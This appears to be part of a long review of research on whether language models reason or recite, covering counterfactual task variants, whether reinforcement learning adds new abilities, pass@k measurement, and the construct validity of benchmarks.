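*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used counterfactual variants of eleven tasks to separate general methods from familiarity. In one variant, models add in base 9 instead of base 10. The method is the same, but it carries at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 35 is 63 and the familiar answer, 62, is wrong. Other variants swap the starting squares of knights and bishops in chess, or number the items of a list in a Python-like language from one instead of zero.

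The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on addition when Wu and colleagues asked it to think step by step. For two-digit addition with no examples in the prompt, they tested it on 1,000 problems in each base.

| Base | Two digits, no examples | Two digits, 16 examples | Four digits, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% | 24.0% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 83.4% |
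| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% | 8.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% | 9.1% |

A low score in base 9 could mean that the model had not understood the instruction. To check, the researchers asked models which number comes after a given one in each base. GPT-4 got 90% of these right in base 9, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of the drop. Models did worse on the other altered tasks too. On programming problems where the numbering of lists affects the answer, GPT-4's success rate fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. On logic problems rewritten to contradict common sense, it fell from 98.8% to 82.7%.

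Both sides of the debate about solved tasks cite these results. Those who stress training data argue that a model with a general method for addition should lose little when the base changes, but GPT-4 lost 60 points. It generally did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Bonial and colleagues take the results as evidence that models can understand familiar material but can't apply it in a new setting, because less of the training data is relevant to the altered task.

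Those who credit models with more general abilities point out that 38.6% is far above chance, since the sum of two two-digit numbers has well over a hundred possible values. By the usual definition, GPT-4 solved addition in every base. Models that did better on a familiar task also tended to do better on its altered version, which would be surprising if the two had nothing in common. The score in base 9 also rose to 88.4% with 16 examples in the prompt, too few to contain the answers to a thousand different sums.

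Each side is right about part of the data, and Wu and colleagues reject the choice between reasoning and reciting, since a model can do both to different degrees. The disagreement lasts because it is about the difference between 98.2% and 38.6%, and both scores are classified the same way when task solvability records only whether a model beat chance.

The size of the drop also depends on how hard the altered task is. Most people would make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10, at least if they had to hurry. Wu and colleagues expect that people would do well with enough time, but they did not test this. Without a human comparison or another measure of difficulty, we can't attribute the whole drop to memorisation.

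### Whether reasoning models have closed the gap

Reasoning models write out long workings, but in early 2025 these did not clearly help with unfamiliar rules. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports tests of 23 models on elementary-school problems with small changes to the conditions. Performance often fell by more than 50%, and by more than 60% for some of the best models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Reasoning models did better than others on the original problems but not on the changed ones. The changes were subtle, so some failures may have come from misreading a condition or taking it for a mistake rather than from inability to solve the new problem.

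Results were more favourable in a later test, *CTE-Bench* (2026), in which models predict how software will behave after someone has altered it. In a small trial with changes whose effects appeared only after a delay, DeepSeek V4-Flash got 54.1% of the affected steps right (20 of 37) with reasoning turned off and 78.4% (29 of 37) with it turned on. With so few steps, the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. Because both results come from the same model, knowledge of the software is unlikely to explain the difference.

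Models' familiarity with the entities in a task still affected their scores in September 2026. *MemoReason* (2026) describes a test in which versions of a task differ only in whether the entities are real or invented. Models did worse with the invented ones. Earlier comparisons also used different questions for the real and invented versions, so the versions could differ in difficulty.

*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on counting identical symbols in a row. Someone who can count should do equally well with any symbol. One leading model counted letters separated by commas reliably up to 89, but only up to 19 when a section sign separated them. Claude Fable 5 managed 317 items, the best model managed 627, and the median was 50. In 77 models that could run with reasoning on or off, turning it on did not change the median, although it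 used far more tokens.

Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the sequence, differences between the models accounted for 77% of the variation in how far they could count, while the symbols and separators by themselves accounted for 6%. A model that counted far in one format usually counted far in the others. As with GPT-4's addition, the results suggest a real but limited skill that depends partly on how the task is presented.

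Low scores in unfamiliar conditions can also hide large differences between models. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10, with 32 attempts at each problem. Some models had similar accuracy on the first attempt but differed greatly in how many problems they solved at least once. A model that sometimes succeeds in an unfamiliar base has at least part of the method, which a model that fails every time may lack.

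Some recent work uses "counterfactual" for a different skill, working out what would have happened if something had been different. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), o4-mini and QwQ-32B were almost perfect at predicting the effect of a change to a program, but got less than half right when they first had to infer something hidden from what the program had actually done. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the best of six models at open-ended "what if" questions but still far from perfect. Both papers use harder tasks rather than familiar ones with a changed rule, so their results don't show whether the gap Wu and colleagues found has closed.

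The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore suggests that the gap has narrowed in some cases, but not that it has disappeared. Repeating all eleven of Wu and colleagues' tasks on the leading models of late 2026 would provide stronger evidence, especially with new rules, because base 9 has been a well-known test since 2023 and developers may have trained on it.

### Proofs that nobody had written

A model cannot solve an open problem by remembering the answer. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean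 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct the next day.

Claude's training data no doubt contained the conjecture many times, along with partial results and failed attempts, but it can't have contained a proof, because none existed. The task had no answer options to compare, and Claude had no realistic chance of producing a valid proof of that length by luck. Lenient marking can't explain the success either, since Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original conjecture, but that statement is far shorter than the proof.

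Claude may have produced the proof through practice or extrapolation. It may have trained on many other proofs, and the argument may combine published techniques. But human mathematicians also build on published techniques, and people still credit them with the ability to prove theorems.

Claude's result with Levent Alpöge is very different from solving a task zero-shot. Alpöge chose the problem and guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The result therefore doesn't show how far Claude would have got alone. Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved problems is a better guide to what models can do on their own, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of its problems without a mathematician's guidance.

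Checking makes a further difference. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. If it has to write the whole proof in one attempt, it will succeed less than once in 10³⁰ attempts. Now suppose that a checker examines each step and the model can try again from the last accepted one. If it has up to R attempts per step, each attempt fails the check with probability ρ, and an accepted step is wrong with probability α, the chance of a correct proof is

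[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

for N steps. Liu and colleagues derive this as a lower bound for a broad class of such procedures. In their example, ρ is 0.5, α is 0.0002, R is 12 and N is 100, which gives a success rate above 95% and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. The model is no better at any single step than before.

Real proofs are harder than this calculation suggests, because Lean can check whether a step is correct but not whether it is useful. Finding a useful route through a long proof is much of what people mean by mathematical ability, and in the case of the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge supplied some of that ability.

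Repeated attempts help even without a checker for each step. Liu and colleagues tested eight models on an existing set of 250 pairs of mathematics problems, in which a model has to solve both problems of a pair in one answer. On average, the models solved 8.2% of the pairs with one attempt. With 32 attempts for the smallest model and 128 for the others, they solved 33.3% at least once. A zero-shot score from a single answer can therefore be far below what the same model achieves as part of a larger system, but the system's success doesn't show that the model is reliable on its own.

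### What success through the intended ability would look like

Paired questions can show whether a model is relying only on the answer options. The Social IQA item about the babysitter Aubrey asks what her employer, Tracy, will want to do next. A test maker could write a second version that asks about Aubrey and has the same three options but a different correct answer. A model that relies only on the options must choose the same answer both times, so it can't get both versions right. A random guesser would get both right one time in nine. Balepur and colleagues recommend pairs of this kind, and counting a pair as correct only when both answers are right would make it much harder for a model to beat the random baseline without the ability the task is meant to test.

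If the ability is general, the score should stay about as high on questions written after the model's training, and when the model has to write its own answers. It should stay above other models' scores after all the models have had the same practice. When a rule changes, the score should fall no further than the added difficulty explains. That difficulty can be measured by how much people slow down or how many more steps the solution needs. A separate check should confirm that the model understood the new rule.

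The rate at which accuracy falls as sums get longer is further evidence of whether a model is adding column by column. Someone who adds this way and has the same chance p of getting each column right will get an n-digit sum right with a probability of about pⁿ. GPT-4 got 38.6% of two-digit sums right in base 9, which corresponds to a p of about 0.62. At that rate, it would get about 24% of three-digit sums and 15% of four-digit sums right. It actually got 32.2% and 14.6%, which is roughly what we would expect from this method. In base 16, it got 74.0% of two-digit sums right, so we would expect about 64% and 55% on the longer sums, but it got only 33.2% and 9.1%. It may therefore have done better on short sums in base 16 partly because it had seen many of them, rather than because its method was more reliable.

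Such patterns can also show where a model's method differs from the one people learn. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT models on long additions rises and falls at regular intervals as the numbers get longer, which column addition gives no reason to expect. The paper traces this to misaligned digits, which occur because a token often contains several digits, and it also finds mistakes in carrying. A model that makes these errors is doing something close to addition. Knowing which errors it makes lets a researcher predict which sums it will get wrong, which isn't possible from an above-chance score alone.

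## Whether later training adds solvable tasks or exposes existing ability

Bigoulaeva and colleagues concluded that pretraining limits what a model can solve, but they studied models with fairly light instruction tuning. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the results. Go programs trained this way found strategies that nobody had taught them. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning also gives language models new abilities or only makes them better at using the ones they already had.

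### Training on problems with checkable answers

A computer can check the answer to many mathematics problems, and it can run a program to see whether it passes a set of tests. This allows training without worked solutions. The model writes several attempts at each problem, often eight, and a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the size of the push is

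(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of eight attempts at a problem is right, that attempt gets an advantage (the weight on its training update) of about +2.65, and each wrong attempt gets about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A model trained like this learns only from attempts it produced itself, which suggests that the base model sets the limit. On the other hand, each update changes what the model will try next. After thousands of updates it may produce solutions that the base model would almost never have written. (Training sometimes begins from a model that has already had instruction tuning, so "starting model" is the more general term.)

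### Counting a problem as solved after many attempts

To find out whether a starting model could already solve a problem, researchers let it try many times. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Since nobody knows p, researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

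1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of possible sets of k attempts in which every attempt is wrong. For example, with two right answers in ten attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The score on a test is the average over its problems.

A model that gets a problem right 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of getting it right at least once in 256 attempts, which is its pass@256. Repeated attempts also help someone who is only guessing. On a four-option question, a guesser has about a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts, so pass@k is useless for multiple-choice tests unless k is very small.

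A claim that a model can solve a problem is incomplete without the number of attempts. Repeated failure never quite proves that a model can't solve a problem, because even after 1,024 failures in a row, its success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The mathematics tests used versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B, with no worked examples in the prompt. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter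 base model led its trained version by about nine points with 128 attempts.

The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B's percentage scores changed as Yue and colleagues trained it on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
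| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training more than doubled the model's success rate on new problems when it had one attempt, but the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell by five percentage points. Most of that drop came after step 150, when the model was improving mainly on problems it had already practised. By step 450 it had been through the training set about 29 times, so too much practice on the same problems may explain part of the drop.

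Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved at least once. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, a starting model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach but doesn't give it new ways of reasoning.

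Factual recall shows a similar pattern. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made models much better at recalling facts in up to 64 attempts, but that their lead over the original models narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. The paper concludes that training mainly makes knowledge the model already has easier to reach.

Yue and colleagues did find that one kind of later training, distillation, raised the whole curve. Distillation trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, and a distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k they tested. Their own evidence therefore shows that pretraining does not set a fixed limit. Their conclusion applies to training in which a model learns only from its own attempts.

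### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A checker that looks only at the final answer accepts attempts that reach it by luck through faulty reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that such attempts make base models look better at large k than they are. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which uses the pass@k formula but counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct and complete. Another language model, with 8 billion parameters, judged each attempt's reasoning several times.

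The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but on the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier tests, whose problems the base model could solve properly in a few attempts, and it showed no improvement on Minerva.

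Lucky guesses are especially likely on AIME because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone picking such numbers at random would get the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Models don't pick evenly from the whole range, but a model whose answers vary more has more chances to guess correctly, and reinforcement learning makes answers less varied. Some of the problems that models seem to lose the ability to solve after training may be ones that the starting model only solved by luck.

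But luck can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 hardest solved problems. On AIME, it did so for five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. Starting models also caught up with the trained models on programming problems, where passing all the tests by accident is very unlikely. The judge in Wen and colleagues' experiment may have put base models at a disadvantage, because it required complete reasoning, and an untidy solution that skips steps can fail that requirement.

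Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO favours correct reasoning. It assumes that correct reasoning is more likely than incorrect reasoning to lead to a right answer. Attempts with correct reasoning then earn above-average rewards, so training makes them more common even though nobody checks the reasoning. Rare correct reasoning can become common this way, but training cannot reinforce correct reasoning that a model never produces.

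### Longer and broader training

Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in 2025 that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. Their method, ProRL, continues reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on many kinds of problems. They reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the starting model had failed to solve even with extensive sampling.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, checked this problem by problem, allowing up to 16,384 attempts on some tests. Of 3,404 problems, a ProRL model with 1.5 billion parameters and its starting model both solved 2,388. The ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model didn't, mostly outside mathematics, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved.

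Those totals don't show large improvements in reliability. On one graph-colouring task, training raised single-attempt success from 12% to 96%, although the models before and after training both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. The losses also need to be interpreted with some caution. On the 2024 AIME, Wu and colleagues report 93.3% for the starting model after 8,192 attempts and 83.3% for a ProRL model, a difference of three problems. Guessing whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would be expected to score over 99.9% with that many attempts.

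The training method may matter as much as the length of training. *BroRL* (2025) reports that a model that had stopped improving under ProRL improved again when it made more attempts per problem. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a different training objective let a 4-billion-parameter model solve three problems from the 2025 AIME that neither its base model nor a GRPO-trained version solved in 4,096 attempts. The model's starting point also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. After fine-tuning on solutions, however, reinforcement learning only made the model's existing successes more frequent.

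### Building new solutions from familiar steps

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can add solvable tasks comes from tasks that combine simpler skills. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a small model on an artificial language with rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter and was rewarded only for the right result. The researchers knew everything the model had trained on and could check every step.

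On the 32 hardest test problems, the pretrained model failed in all 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by going straight from "bae" to "a". These shortcuts appeared readily only when the pretraining data included runs of consecutive reductions, rather than the same number of reductions scattered throughout.

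Abdulsalam and colleagues got similar results with Qwen3-4B, which learned to simplify logical circuits. After training, it solved 57 of 160 harder problems within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. In both experiments, though, the problems were hard because the ordinary step-by-step solution exceeded a limit on answer length. With a higher limit, the starting models might have solved many of them step by step.

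In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. Its success rate rose from almost zero to 60–70% on combinations of skills it had not practised together, but stayed near zero on new kinds of motion.

Tool use also gives a model more to combine. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching, and allowed 64 attempts with up to five searches each. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved five that the starting model had not and missed one that it had. On mathematics, which it had not practised, it gained three and lost three. If gains and losses were equally likely, chance alone would produce a split of five to one or better about 11% of the time, so the search result is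 suggestive at most. *KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for another search agent, whose best result in two attempts beat its starting model's best in 16. But 16 attempts may be too few for this comparison, because the starting models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed more than that to catch up.

### Predicting what training will achieve

If a model can learn only from its successes, its success rate before training should predict the results of training. Suppose the model makes a group of eight attempts at each of 2,000 problems. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, about 16 groups will contain a right answer. If one in a million succeeds, the model would have to go through the whole set about 60 times to expect one right answer. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) argues that the expected number of successful groups, which researchers can estimate beforehand, determines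 whether training only sharpens what a model already does. Near the threshold, the outcome depends on luck, so a single training run can be misleading.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested the idea on three small models that had learned two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the digits and adding three to the first one. Each model could do both operations almost perfectly but never combined them correctly in 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems. Reinforcement learning did not help two of the models, but it raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, from zero to 48%. Gemma had already solved six of the 2,000 training problems before this training began, which was apparently enough for reinforcement learning to work. When Qu showed Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models that had failed, just 100 examples of combined operations, its success rate rose to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised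 it to 45%.

*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) found the same dependence in physics problems where a familiar formula stops applying. Qwen3-8B learned to handle all ten cases in which more than 10% of its original attempts were correct, but only six of the 32 in which fewer than 0.5% were correct. Some of its rare early successes were coincidences.

Forecasts for individual problems are less accurate. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined 18 trained versions of two small models on competition problems that the starting models solved less than about 10% of the time. Versions of the same starting model largely improved on the same problems, even when different groups trained them. The starting model's success rate and other measures taken before training explained only 24% to 30% of the predictable differences in improvement. The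 gains of one existing trained version predicted the next version's gains better. The two starting models improved on mostly different problems, with a correlation of only 0.25. This supports the view that pretraining shapes what later training can do, but a starting model's score captures that influence poorly.

### Possible, affordable and reliable

Much of the disagreement comes from three different meanings of "the model can solve it".

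"Existing ability" may mean only that the model gives a correct solution some probability above zero. This is true of nearly every model and problem. The usual final step of a language model gives every token a positive probability, so even a network with random weights would eventually write a correct proof. Some sampling settings, including those Yue and colleagues used, exclude unlikely tokens, but this is a choice about how to run the model. If any probability above zero counts as existing ability, no training could add a new one.

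It is more useful to call a task solvable when the model can find a solution at an affordable cost. The expected cost is the price of an attempt divided by the chance of success. At ten cents an attempt, a solution that appears 1% of the time costs about $10 to find, and one that appears once in a billion attempts costs about $100 million. Training that raises the success rate from one in a billion to 1% has, for practical purposes, added an ability.

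In the strongest sense, a task is solvable if the model succeeds at it nearly every time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, recommends reporting pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability, and not switching between them without saying so.

Pass's measure of a prompt's value, in which each bit doubles the chance of success, can also describe training. Going from 12% to 96% on graph colouring is a gain of three bits. The starting model could have matched that rate with about 25 attempts per problem, if every problem was equally hard for it. Gemma's gain in Qu's experiment is at least ten bits, since its original success rate on the test problems was probably below 0.03%. The two results differ in degree, although the first looks like exposure of an existing ability and the second looks like a new one.

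Which meaning of "solvable" matters in practice depends on whether the user can recognise a right answer. A programmer with good tests can run a model 100 times and keep the version that works. A patient asking about a medicine sees one reply and couldn't pick the right one out of 256, so the patient needs a model that answers reliably.

Becoming more reliable on short tasks also makes a model more likely to complete longer ones. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each right 60% of the time, it will complete the task about once in 27,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. So a developer who finds that training only made a model more reliable has no reason to assume that its abilities on long tasks stayed the same.

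The risk of deliberate misuse usually depends on how many attempts an attacker can afford, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked and try again, unless failed attempts alert the defenders. A safety test should therefore allow that many attempts. For accidents, even very rare behaviour matters. A model that does something harmful once in a million uses will do so about 100 times in 100 million uses, but a test with 1,000 attempts will almost certainly miss it.

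### What would settle the dispute

The experiments on combined skills suggest that reinforcement learning can add new abilities, if "new" means that the model previously couldn't solve the tasks with a practical amount of compute. They don't show how often this happens on realistic problems, or with the far larger training runs used for leading models.

A better test would use problems that a model can't solve by luck, such as proofs in Lean or programs with thorough hidden tests. Researchers would fix a budget in tokens instead of attempts, so that a limit on answer length doesn't determine the result. They would also draw two batches of attempts from each model. A problem with a 1% success rate has about a 47% chance of being solved in 64 attempts, so two batches from the same model would disagree about it half the time. Some apparent gains and losses are surely due to this chance variation.

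If training mostly exposes existing ability, the starting model should solve nearly all the problems the trained model solves once it has a moderately larger budget. If training adds ability, a gap should remain on problems whose separate steps the starting model can already do. Repeating the comparison at several model sizes and training lengths would show whether the gap grows. Outsiders can do this with open models, but only OpenAI has the base model needed to do it for GPT-6 Astra.

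## Whether solved tasks predict performance elsewhere

People usually read benchmark results to learn how a model will do on other tasks. An accountant who reads that a model solves a set of tax problems wants to know how it will do on next week's tax returns, which aren't in the set. Training, prompts and extra attempts can all increase the number of tasks a model solves, but knowing which tasks it solves helps the accountant only if that predicts its results on others.

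Measurement researchers argue that a score describes a capability only once someone has shown a link between the two. A score shows how a model answered certain questions in a certain format, whereas a claim that the model can reason also covers countless questions it was never asked. A test's name is not evidence for that broader claim, because its makers chose the name before they knew why models would do well or badly.

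Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, may depend partly on how well a model reasons. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks without worked examples and compared the rankings. The ranking by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies publish with a new model, so a model may appear less biased than its predecessor mainly because it reasons better.

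### Construct validity, with reasoning as an example

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to establish it. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three of their accounts and asks which suits language models.

Denny Borsboom's causal account is the most demanding because it requires that the ability exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. For a language model, researchers would have to find something inside the network that amounts to reasoning. They have found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, but nothing so broad. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask instead whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. The same result might justify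 using a model to sort email but not to advise patients. Freiesleben objects that this inferential account offers little help in working out what reasoning is.

Freiesleben prefers the account that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, in which an ability gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to tasks and to other abilities. To measure reasoning, a researcher would set out the network before writing questions. Freiesleben borrows a network from psychology, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. The tasks under reasoning include continuing sequences, judging logical arguments and planning.

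To test models on sequences, a researcher might ask what comes after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The questions should cover the whole range of sequence problems and be new to the models, which rules out this example because the Fibonacci sequence is all over the web. A second sequence test written by other people should rank models in much the same order. If anyone plans to use the score to choose a model for a job, it should also correlate with results on that job.

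After doing this for every task, the researcher combines the scores into a weighted average and checks it against the rest of the network. In people, reasoning correlates with working memory, and researchers expect it to be largely unrelated to emotional intelligence. If models' scores show a different pattern, the tests or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is less mature than psychological testing.

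That default may be unfair to the tests. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they matched one another. Under the human theory, this result would count against many tests at once. It seems at least as likely that abilities are related differently in language models than in people, a possibility Freiesleben accepts. In that case, nobody yet has the network his method needs.

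### What having a capability involves

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from how philosophers analyse human abilities. They imagine Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He might still be unable to spot a forgery, because he might have memorised these vases or separated undamaged vases from damaged ones. They propose that a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

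A model is trying to add if its output changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. Trying, in this sense, doesn't require intentions. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it would still be 57 if the user changed 23 to 24, so the model was not trying to add. An evaluator would discard such outputs and measure the success rate on the rest.

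Harding and Sharadin's account can separate models that look the same when measured by task solvability. Suppose one model works on 200 of 1,000 four-option questions, gets 190 of them right, and guesses on the other 800, for a score of about 39%. Another model works on all 1,000 and gets 390 right. Both score well above chance. On this account, the first model has a reliable ability over a limited range of questions, and the second is unreliable throughout.

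Harding and Sharadin discuss limits of the approach. For some tasks, such as translation, it is hard to change the wording without also changing the task. Behaviour alone can't distinguish two abilities that always produce the same outputs. The required level of reliability also depends on the purpose, and if the ability is producing hate speech, a single success may be too many.

### How benchmarks measure up

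*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often benchmark makers do this kind of work. Twenty-nine expert reviewers assessed 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Give evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
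| Choose at least some questions at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Take questions only from datasets that were easy to get | 12.3% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of contested concepts such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Sometimes the only evidence of validity was a suggestion that the design matched what users want. These percentages are approximate because reviewers often disagreed. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

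Poor sampling of questions can make a benchmark score misleading even when every question is sound. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic manageable, so a model's score may not predict how it does on similar problems with awkward numbers.

A defender of benchmarks can reply that rough measures are often good enough. People used thermometers for two centuries before physicists had a satisfactory theory of heat. Models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath's hardest tier to solving almost all of it in little more than a year. GPT-6 Astra, which nearly completed the tier, also solved two problems that no mathematician had solved. Someone who had trusted the rough test would have been less surprised by this than someone waiting for a validated one.

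The reply is convincing about the general direction of progress and large differences between models, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a particular model is safe or useful for a particular job. BBQ scores, for example, could rise steadily with overall progress and still be a poor measure of bias.

### Whether a good model on one test is good on others

Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for pairs in different categories, such as a mathematics test and a coding test.

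Epoch AI points out that part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose two tests rank five models from 2020 and five from 2025. Every newer model beats every older one on both tests, but within each group the two tests' rankings are unrelated. The rank correlation across all ten models would still average about 0.76, even though a buyer choosing among the 2025 models could not use their ranking on one test to predict their ranking on the other.

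Desai and colleagues found that a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. When they classified formats only by whether a language model marks the test, a shared subject no longer predicted agreement at all. Some of the skill that carries over between tests is therefore skill with a type of question or a type of marker.

Researchers have looked for a common factor behind the correlations. One method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this sum captures about half of the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight. A smaller component separates models that are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Its five highest-scoring models are all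 versions of Anthropic's Claude. This component is only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents.

Epoch AI's article offers two explanations for the common factor. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but a high general score would be a good sign for tasks that no developer has trained for only if the ability is shared.

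Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the common factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, it captured 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. With four models and four tests, unrelated scores would typically produce a first component that captures around 60% of the variation. The 64% figure is therefore weak evidence of any common factor, and the fall could be due to which models happened to have complete results. Krakauer also describes the sample as too small to confirm a second factor.

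Other studies have found one, two or three factors. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the models tested and to benchmark collections that cover too few kinds of task.

### Separating ability from size

Large models tend to do better than small ones on almost everything, so a common factor in their scores might measure little more than size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this on 19 difficult BIG-Bench tasks, using results from a public leaderboard of open models. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. When Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters predicted, the average fell to 0.48, so among models of similar size, those that do better on one task still tend to do better on others.

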